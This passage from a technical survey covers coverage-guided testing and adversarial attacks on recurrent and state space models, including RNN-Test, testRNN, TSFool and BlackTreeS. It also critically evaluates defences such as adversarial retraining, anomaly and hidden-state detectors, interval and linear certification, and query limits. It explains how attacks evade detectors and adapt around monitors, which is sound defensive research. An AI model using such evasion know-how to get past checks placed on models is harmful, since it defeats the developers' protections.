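The method exploits a regularity inside the LSTM. The hidden state h_t is the output gate multiplied by tanh(c_t), where c_t is the memory cell, so h_t normally rises with c_t. According to Guo and colleagues, it also rises with the previous hidden state h_{t−1}. RNN-Test looks for an input that breaks this pattern by increasing

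h_{t−1} + c_t − h_t,

summed over the layers of the network. It does this at one randomly chosen time step, or at several if the input has hundreds of steps.

Suppose a unit has a cell value of 1 and an output gate of 0.9. Its hidden value is 0.9 × tanh(1), or about 0.69. If the cell value rises to 2, its tanh rises from 0.76 to 0.96, so the hidden value can fall only if the gate's value drops. With the gate at 0.3, the hidden value is 0.29. The cell value has risen by 1 and the hidden value has fallen by 0.4, so the objective has grown by about 1.4.

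This objective does not use the output or the correct answer, so it is easy to apply to any LSTM. But an input with very inconsistent states may still produce the right output, so the tester has to run the altered input to find out.

### Two coverage measures for the objective

RNN-Test can add a second term that raises coverage, measured in one of two ways.

Hidden-state coverage counts an entry of a hidden-state vector as covered once it has been the largest entry. Guo and colleagues reason that the largest entry has the most influence on the model's next prediction. Each input makes one entry the largest at each step and layer, so fully covering a vector with 200 entries takes at least 200 inputs. Coverage is therefore always low in tests with only a few dozen inputs.

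Cell-state coverage applies only to LSTMs. It divides the range of tanh(c_t), from −1 to 1, into five sections and counts how many cell values fall into each. Most values lie near the middle, so the search pushes values towards the outer sections.

Neither measure needs training data, unlike those of testRNN and DeepStellar. For both measures, RNN-Test picks entries that are close to being covered, adds them to the objective, and takes the gradient of the sum with respect to the input. Pure coverage guidance uses only the added entries as the objective.

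Guo and colleagues compare these measures with a very coarse version of neuron coverage, which treats the whole hidden vector at each step as one neuron. A language model with two layers and ten steps then has only 20 neurons, and four or fewer inputs cover them all. The testRNN paper counts each entry of the vector separately, which gives more neurons to cover, but coverage still saturated quickly.

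### From a gradient to a word

For audio, RNN-Test adds the calculated change directly to the input. For text, the replacement must be a real word or character, so RNN-Test moves the embedding at the chosen position along the gradient in small steps and looks up the nearest vocabulary entry after each one. It stops at the first entry that differs from the original, so each text changes by one word or one character.

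Papernot and colleagues choose the replacement whose direction best matches the signs of the gradient. RNN-Test chooses by distance, which avoids jumps to remote words, but it still does not check grammar or meaning. In one example, "no it was n't black Monday" becomes "no it was n't black $".

That replacement raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, from 260 to 514. Some of the increase is correct behaviour, because a good model should give "black $" a lower probability than "black Monday".

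### Results against three other methods

Guo and colleagues compared RNN-Test with random changes and with versions of FGSM and DLFuzz adapted to recurrent networks. They tested a language model, a spelling corrector and DeepSpeech, running each method three times. The table gives perplexity for the language model and word errors for the other two, so higher numbers mean the model performed worse. The word-error figures appear to be average counts per text, not percentages.

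| Method | Language model: perplexity | Spelling: errors | Spelling: success | DeepSpeech: errors | DeepSpeech: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 150.5 | 5.63 | – | 5.50 | – |
| Random | 230.0 | 7.10 | 64.58% | 5.35 | 40.67% |
| FGSM-based | 240.1 | 7.19 | 73.61% | 6.65 | 90% |
| DLFuzz-based | 233.4 | 7.07 | 73.61% | 6.18 | 67.5% |
| RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage | 285.1 | 7.40 | 73.61% | 8.10 | 100% |
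| RNN-Test, cell-state coverage | 277.4 | 7.49 | 76.39% | 7.80 | 100% |

Generating an altered input took an average of 3 seconds for the language model, 11 for the spelling corrector and 24 for DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about an hour per recording, but it had to make the model output an exact phrase.

RNN-Test counts any drop in performance as a success, so one extra wrong word in a transcript that already has five is enough. The DeepSpeech results show how weak this criterion is. Random noise succeeded on 40.67% of attempts, although the average number of errors fell from 5.50 to 5.35. Pure cell-state coverage succeeded on 55% and also lowered the average to 5.35. Noise makes some transcripts slightly worse and others slightly better, and the success rate counts only those that got worse.

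The average number of errors is better evidence. RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage added 2.6 errors per recording, compared with 1.15 for the FGSM-based method. However, Guo and colleagues report no separate perturbation sizes for the other methods, so some of this lead could come from larger perturbations. The test also used only 20 clips, so the gap between success rates of 100% and 90% is two clips.

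The differences on the spelling corrector are smaller still. Nearly all its success rates correspond to a whole number of successes out of 72, which suggests 72 attempts per method. If so, RNN-Test's best result is 55 successes, compared with 53 for the FGSM-based method.

It is also unclear which part of RNN-Test accounts for its results. Guo and colleagues give no error figures for the inconsistency objective without coverage. When they added their coverage measures to the FGSM-based method on DeepSpeech, the success rate stayed at 90% and the average number of errors rose only from 6.65 to between 6.75 and 6.80, so the inconsistency objective is probably responsible for most of the gain on speech. On the spelling corrector, however, cell-state coverage alone caused more errors (8.00) than the full method (7.49).

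### The comparison with testRNN

On a digit classifier, RNN-Test produced adversarial inputs at a rate of 69.6% with hidden-state coverage and 55.8% with cell-state coverage. The rates listed for testRNN are 1.3% with random mutation and 3.15% with targeted mutation. Guo and colleagues present the difference as an advantage of 52.65 to 66.45 percentage points for RNN-Test, but the two tools' rates measure different things.

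Guo and colleagues took testRNN's figures from the testRNN paper, which tested a different network. That network had two LSTM layers and 98.7% accuracy, while Guo and colleagues' network had one layer and 96.88% accuracy.

The access differs as well. RNN-Test follows gradients, whereas testRNN's targeted mutation makes random changes and keeps those that raise coverage.

The stopping rules matter most when comparing the two success rates. testRNN kept mutating inputs until it had 2,000 tests, and 63 of them (3.15% of tries) were adversarial. RNN-Test worked through 500 images, moving to the next as soon as it found an adversarial version, and succeeded on 348 (69.6% of images). If every try had an independent 3.15% chance of success, about 37 tries per image would be enough to succeed on 69.6% of the images.

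The tries are not independent, because failures cluster on a few fragile seeds. In the later testRNN results, which allow a fairer comparison, targeted mutation succeeded on 32 of 200 digits (16%), with about 50 tests per digit. RNN-Test still leads, as a method with gradients should, but by a factor of about four instead of 22.

### Whether coverage predicts errors

Coverage-guided testing assumes that tests which reach more of a model's behaviour find more of its errors. Guo and colleagues checked this on their three sequence models and found weak positive or negative correlations between coverage and damage. They don't publish the figures, and the methods' coverage values were mostly within about 5% of each other, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, their results give no reason to prefer a test suite for its higher coverage.

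The best test of coverage guidance is to add it while keeping the mutations and the number of tests the same. Huang and colleagues' comparison of random and targeted mutation comes closest to this, and the gain in adversarial inputs was between 3% and 19% on their classifiers. This gain may slightly understate the effect of coverage, because testRNN can also use coverage to decide which inputs to mutate first, whatever the type of mutation.

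Huang and colleagues reply that coverage does not have to track adversarial inputs closely. In their view, a tester should look for varied and natural failures, since fixing thirty versions of the same error does little for reliability. They measured variety by the angles between the changes found around a seed. For two digits, testRNN's changes pointed in more varied directions than DeepStellar's, and a gradient attack's changes varied least. testRNN's changes were also about half as large as those from the other two methods.

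This is a fair argument for fuzzing, but a weaker one for coverage guidance. A gradient attack changes a given seed in much the same direction each time, while random mutations rarely share a direction, so random mutation would score well on variety without any guidance. A tester who wants failures from more seeds can also start with more seeds.

Coverage is also a questionable stopping rule. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing two models by testing each until it reaches the same temporal coverage, then counting the failures. For one pair of film-review classifiers, this took 5,841 tests on the first and 1,575 on the second. The first had a lower share of adversarial tests (3.9% compared with 4.7%) but more affected seeds (138 compared with 68). It therefore looks more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second, though the number of affected seeds partly reflects how many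 tests were run.

Such doubts extend beyond recurrent models. Guo, Tao and colleagues attribute a 2021 dip in publications on coverage to growing scepticism about the measures, and still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Newer models

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) applies the fuzzing loop to another kind of system, language models that look up documents before answering. Coverage depends on which passages the system has retrieved during testing, so the tester needs to see those passages but not the model's internal states.

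The main tools for recurrent models date from 2018 to 2021, and no coverage tool appears to have been published for Mamba or RWKV. DeepStellar's method would be the easiest to adapt, because it needs only a state vector after each step. testRNN's boundary coverage uses a forget gate, which Mamba lacks, but Mamba's step size acts as a gate and could replace it.

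## Defences tested against search attacks

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. To judge a defence, it helps to know whether the attacker searched again on the defended model, and whether the attacker knew about the defence and changed the search to get round it. Researchers call an attack with such a change adaptive. Few tests on recurrent models include an adaptive attack, and defences give much less protection in those that do.

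### Retraining on altered inputs

The simplest defence is to retrain the model with correctly labelled adversarial inputs added to its training data. Alzantot and colleagues tried this against their own genetic attack, which needs the victim model's confidence scores. They generated 1,000 adversarial reviews from the IMDB training set, added them to the existing 25,000 reviews and trained the LSTM from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust on the test set than the original model. They call the experiment preliminary and give no success rate for attacks on the retrained model.

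Alzantot and colleagues take the failure of adversarial training as a sign that their attack produces diverse inputs. It may matter as much that the adversarial reviews made up less than 4% of the training set and all came from attacks on the old model. Full adversarial training generates new adversarial inputs against the current model at every step. This attack took 43.5 seconds per successful review, so a single pass through 25,000 reviews would take more than 12 days on one graphics card.

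Jia and colleagues rejected full adversarial training for this reason and tried a method that takes less computation. They added four versions of every training review, with words replaced at random by permitted synonyms. The retrained LSTM was 33.0% accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 6.9% for an LSTM trained normally. Enough random changes therefore helped, but the attack still fooled the model on most reviews. Adding up to 64 versions per review did not make a convolutional network highly robust either, because random sampling misses almost all of the possible versions.

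*TSFool* retrains an LSTM on heartbeat time series from ECG200, using series altered either by PGD or by its own grey-box attack. After 100 passes through the data, the two models had similar error rates on adversarial test series. The error on ordinary series rose with PGD and fell late in training with TSFool. One possible reason is that TSFool moves series towards misclassified series of the same class, so training on the results may correct those errors directly.

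The study reports these results only as charts for one small dataset, without identifying which attack produced the adversarial test series. If each model was tested only against the attack used in its training, similar error rates are weak evidence about which model is more robust. Neither model was tested against Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump after retraining.

To improve a language model, Guo and colleagues retrained it after adding 82.5 KB of text altered by RNN-Test, their gradient-based testing tool, to the 5.1 MB of training text. Perplexity on the test set fell from 117.53 to 102.75, an improvement of 12.6%. But this measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and they report no new attack on the retrained model. Perplexity on the validation set, which is also ordinary text, improved by only 1.2%, from 122.4 to 121.0, so the larger gain on the test set may be partly due to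 chance or to differences between the two sets.

Retraining against one attack may also leave a model open to other kinds of attack. Anand and Pappas adversarially train a state space forecaster against gradient attacks, but not against their own rescaling attack. Training against rescaling would be harder, because a model that learned to ignore a 10% rise in electricity use would make worse forecasts whenever use really did rise by 10%.

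### Detectors that examine the input

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. One trained on ordinary series reconstructs similar series well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can flag an unusual series. Ding and colleagues ran such a detector on the series each attack produced for UWave, a dataset of hand gestures.

Their percentages match whole numbers out of all 88 test series, including those on which the attack failed. This makes it possible to work out how many series could have fooled the LSTM without setting off the detector:

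| Attack | Access | Fooled the LSTM | Flagged | Fooled the LSTM unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 10 | 33 | 0 to 10 |
| PGD | White-box | 19 | 24 | 0 to 19 |
| Substitute model | Victim's outputs | 6 | 88 | 0 |
| NES | Score-based | 5 | 88 | 0 |
| SPSA | Score-based | 17 | 88 | 0 |
| AutoZOOM | Score-based | 17 | 80 | 0 to 8 |
| BlackTreeS | Score-based | 24 | 6 | 18 to 24 |

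The detector flagged 100% of the series generated by SPSA but only 6.8% of those generated by BlackTreeS. BlackTreeS is adaptive in a limited sense, because it changes few time steps to evade this type of detector but does not query the detector or use its score. The other attacks were not designed to account for the detector.

Ding and colleagues found that, on UWave, a change had to stay below about 0.08 in Euclidean norm to escape detection. At that limit, a change spread evenly over all 945 values can alter each by 0.0026, while one spread evenly over a fiftieth of the values can alter each by 0.018, about seven times as much. They put the gain at about fifty times, apparently because they divided the norm by the number of values instead of by its square root.

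Avoiding detection depends on which positions are changed, as well as how many. Replacing the tree search with a random choice of the same number of positions raised the average detection rate over five models from 14.3% to 49.8%. Poorly chosen positions probably need larger changes to have any effect.

How often the detector flagged unaltered series is not reported. It flagged all of SPSA's series, but so would a detector that flags everything. However, it did not flag 82 of the 88 series from BlackTreeS, which differ from the originals at only some time steps, so false alarms were probably uncommon.

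The detector flagged 37.5% of FGSM's series when the victim was the LSTM and 95.5% when it was a convolutional network. This difference is harder to explain, because FGSM moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. If the LSTM's gradients for many early readings rounded to zero, FGSM would have left those readings alone and made a smaller overall change. This would also fit FGSM's low success rate on the LSTM.

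*TSFool* tests four general anomaly detectors on series altered to fool its LSTMs. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around ordinary data. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate an item from the rest. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around an item with the density around its neighbours. The fourth is an LSTM. The table gives average detection rates over ten datasets.

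| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.9% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 13.0% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.6% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| TSFool | 10.1% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 32.2% |

PGD made by far the largest changes of the four attacks, and the detectors caught it most often. HopSkipJump made smaller changes than TSFool but was detected more often, so the size of the changes does not explain how the other attacks ranked. TSFool mostly blends two real series of the same class, which probably leaves fewer irregularities than HopSkipJump's random directions.

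These detectors also raised many false alarms. In the HopSkipJump test, only 13.8% of the LSTM detector's alarms were correct, or about six false alarms for each correct one. This share depends on how many ordinary items the test included, but the study does not report that number or whether it counted whole series or single time steps.

None of the four attacks used information about the detectors. Using such information made the white-box attack by Sokerin and colleagues much harder to detect. High detection rates against attacks that ignore the detector are therefore weak evidence of protection.

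### Detectors that read the hidden state

A developer can also monitor the hidden state, which an outsider can't see. Du and colleagues use DeepStellar's map of hidden states to compare the paths that different inputs take through the network, and report 97% accuracy at detecting adversarial inputs. That accuracy may be too low for a busy service. If the detector is right about 97% of both ordinary and adversarial inputs, and one input in a thousand is adversarial, it raises about 31 false alarms for each adversarial input it catches.

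An attacker can adapt to such a monitor without seeing the hidden state. If the service openly refuses suspicious inputs, the attacker learns something about the detector from each refusal, and a label-only search can treat the refusal as another failed query. The attacker learns less if the service silently logs those inputs instead.

*SpectralGuard* (2026) is part of the work on detecting hidden state poisoning in state space models. Mamba already computes how much of the old state survives each token, so a developer can check for sudden losses with little extra computation. However, monitoring only the first layer could be misleading, because the phrases that overwrite that layer's state most completely are not the most damaging.

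### Interval bounds through a recurrent model

Certification tries to prove that no attack can work on a given input. The developer computes bounds on the model's output that hold for every allowed change to that input. If the label is correct even in the worst case within those bounds, no search can find an adversarial input in the allowed set, whatever the attacker knows. Computing the bounds requires white-box access, which the developer has.

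Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the model. Take the toy alarm, h_t = −0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t, with the readings (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), and suppose an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.05:

1. h_1 lies between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. h_2 lies between −0.5 × 0.45 + 0.55 = 0.325 and −0.5 × 0.35 + 0.65 = 0.475.
3. h_3 lies between −0.5 × 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.0125 and −0.5 × 0.325 + 0.35 = 0.1875.

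The alarm goes off whenever h_3 is above zero, so no change of this size can silence it. With a limit of 0.1 per reading, the lower bound on h_3 is −0.075 and the certificate fails. A real attack exists in this case, because FGSM reached exactly that value.

Jia and colleagues extended IBP to LSTMs and to word substitutions. For each word, they draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted replacements. Suppose "dull" has the two-number embedding (−0.8, 0.3), "drab" has (−0.6, 0.1) and "boring" has (−0.9, 0.2). The box then spans −0.9 to −0.6 in the first number and 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It also contains points such as (−0.6, 0.3) that belong to no word, so the certificate must also hold for inputs the attacker cannot produce.

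Inside an LSTM, the gates multiply numbers that are both uncertain. The smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of the two ranges, so checking four products is enough. Suppose one unit has these bounds at some step:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Old memory | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Input gate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New content | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Output gate | 0.5 | 0.8 |

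The forget gate times the old memory lies between 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The input gate times the new content lies between 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The new memory is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0.10 and 0.75. The hidden value is the output gate times the tanh of the new memory, so it lies between about 0.05 and 0.51. If this were the last step and the model classified a review as positive whenever the hidden value was above zero, no permitted substitution could change the label.

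In this single step, the uncertainty about the memory grew from 0.2 to 0.65. Part of that growth may be overestimation, because the memory can reach 0.75 only if the forget gate, the input gate and the new content are all at their highest together. All three depend on the same word, and there may be no replacement word that maximizes them all at once. Over a long review, the overestimation builds up until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

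### Training a model to be certifiable

Because of this excess, Jia and colleagues trained their models to keep the bounds tight. Training minimises

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss under attack),

where κ sets the weight of the second term. For the LSTM, κ rose to 0.8 while the boxes around the words grew from single points to full size. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered the share of development reviews that IBP could certify from 62.5% to 43.7%. The models also learn a transformation of the word embeddings that makes the boxes fit better. Without it, a convolutional network never got above 52.2% on the same measure.

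The next table compares this method with ordinary training and the random synonym versions on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which IBP proves that every permitted version gets the right label.

| Training | CNN: under genetic attack | CNN: certified | LSTM: under genetic attack | LSTM: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Four random versions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
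| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The attack gives an upper limit on a model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and the certificate gives a lower limit. For the LSTM trained with IBP, this accuracy must lie between 63.0% and 64.7%. An attacker with a better search, or with full access to the model, could therefore lower its measured accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points using the same word lists. For the LSTM trained on random versions, the accuracy could be between 0% and 33.0%.

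The protection lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues do not give the corresponding loss for the LSTM. The LSTM's certified accuracy was 11 points below the convolutional network's, which they attribute to the long chain of computations through which loose bounds can grow.

Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, but checking the finished model is fast. On the convolutional network, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

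An LSTM can also learn to protect information over several steps. In an artificial task, the model had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word. IBP certified the LSTM on all 1,000 test sequences. The sequences had at most ten words, so the result is weak evidence about reviews with hundreds.

The genetic attack still fooled the IBP-trained convolutional network, but mostly on reviews that the network already classified with low confidence. Only 14% of the successful attacks were on reviews with an original confidence above 70%, compared with 92% for the network with ordinary training. A service could therefore catch many of the remaining attacks by sending low-confidence reviews to a human, although this result may not carry over to the LSTM.

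The guarantee covers only substitutions on the permitted list, not inserted or deleted words or the misspellings that DeepWordBug uses. Jia and colleagues say IBP could in principle handle misspellings, though each word has many more possible misspellings than permitted substitutions.

The synonym list may also make certificates too easy to obtain. Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the list's vocabulary, because a model could otherwise have relied on words that the attacker was not allowed to change. But 24,389 of the 50,000 remaining words have no permitted substitutes either. A model that relies on those words would lose some of its protection against an attacker with a different synonym list.

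### Tighter bounds with lines and planes

Interval bounds can be too wide when two numbers depend on the same input, because they treat the numbers as independent. Suppose a reading x can vary by 0.1 either way, and two hidden units copy it. The difference between the units is always zero, but interval bounds allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Linear bounds avoid this error because they express each number in terms of x, so the two copies cancel.

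Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) used linear bounds to produce what they describe as the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks, in *POPQORN*. For a plain recurrent network, they enclose each curved activation function between two straight lines. They then work backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing each function with the line that gives the safe bound. This gives two linear functions of the input that enclose the output, and their worst cases are easy to calculate.

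LSTMs and GRUs need a further step because they multiply gates by states. Each product depends on two numbers, so its graph is a surface instead of a curve. Ko and colleagues enclose each surface between two planes, which they find by gradient descent.

A binary search over ε finds how much change an input is guaranteed to withstand. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the search moves to a larger ε, and otherwise to a smaller one. No attack can succeed with a change at each step smaller than the largest ε that passes. This value is compared with the changes found by an adapted version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which give an upper limit on the smallest change that works.

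The guaranteed minimum generally fell as the number of time steps grew, and computing time rose steeply. For 1,000 inputs on 16 graphics cards, the calculation took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14, or about 4 and 23 minutes of graphics-card time per input. Even if time grew only in proportion to length, a 315-step UWave series would take almost nine hours on one card.

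Ko and colleagues can also compute the guarantee for a change at a single time step, which gives the developer a white-box counterpart to the searches for influential positions. A step with a high guaranteed minimum is hard to exploit alone, but a low minimum may mean either that the step is a weak point or that the bound is loose.

Later work has extended these methods in several directions:

- ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification), as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes it, saves work on text by storing the LSTM's hidden states for altered strings that begin in the same way.
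- *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies systems that read text in images, and bounds their LSTM layers with planes from an earlier method called Prover.
- *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) looks for planes that fit an LSTM's surfaces more closely, by reducing a combination of the enclosed volume and the surface area.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) tightens the bounds of plain recurrent networks by dividing the problem into cases. ReLU, for example, returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. If the input can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.09, a straight line that bounds the output from above has to pass over the bend at zero, where it allows an output of 0.028 instead of 0. Treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases removes this error,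 because ReLU is a straight line in each.

In an example with invented bounds, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival class at most 0.21, so the rival could win and there is no certificate. After the split into two cases, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in the first case, and the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the second. The correct class scores higher in both cases, which proves that the label cannot change.

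Each split can double the number of cases, so ten splits can produce 1,024. Lin and Hong therefore split only the units with the most influence on the output. They start with the early time steps, because an error there carries into every later step. In tests on small images and pen strokes presented as sequences, this method certified more inputs than linear bounds alone, but it took longer. The tests did not include LSTMs.

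### Filtering the input

A filter changes the input before it reaches the model. A spellchecker, for example, would undo many of DeepWordBug's misspellings. To stop synonym attacks, a developer could give every word in a group of synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping one for another would not affect the model.

Jia and colleagues considered this and found that it would destroy too much information. Each group has to include the synonyms of every word in it, or the attacker can still swap some pairs. The chains of synonyms that cause semantic drift would therefore put "good" and "bad" in the same group. A sentiment classifier with that filter would resist all such swaps, but it could not tell many favourable reviews from hostile ones.

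### Hidden scores and query limits

A service can also make the search itself harder by hiding its confidence scores or by limiting queries. Ding and colleagues note that practical time-series services typically limit the rate of queries and may charge for them. The two measures affect each kind of search differently:

| Search | Effect of hiding scores | Effect of limiting queries |
|---|---|---|
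| Greedy search | No way to rank words by confidence | Fails mainly on long texts |
| Genetic and swarm search | Needs another measure of fitness, such as similarity to the original | Too few rounds to improve the population |
| Gradient estimation and SimBA | Small steps show no progress | Less accurate slopes or fewer changed values |
| Boundary search | None | Leaves a larger change |
| Substitute model | Little, since labels are enough for training | Less training data and fewer tries |
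| Rescaling and hand-written phrases | None | None |

The best evidence on hiding scores comes from Rosenberg and colleagues' attack on event logs. Hiding the scores cut the weakest search's success rate by about two-thirds, but the strongest search's by only a tenth. The defence therefore gives much less protection against an attacker who chooses a suitable search. It also deprives legitimate users of information they may need, such as a warning that the model is unsure.

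A query limit mostly delays an attack. If a service allows 100 queries a day, a TextFooler attack on a short film review takes two days, because it needs an average of 126 queries. BlackTreeS would need about two to three weeks to change 100 positions in a UWave series, and HopSkipJump about eight months to complete the 50 rounds used in *TSFool*. An attacker with ten accounts could divide these times by ten, unless the service detects that the accounts are sending nearly identical inputs.

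Query limits also do little against attackers who prepare elsewhere. SEP-Attack needs at most ten tries on the victim model for each text. Hu and Tan's generator needs many labels only during training, and the attacker can collect them slowly and from unrelated inputs.
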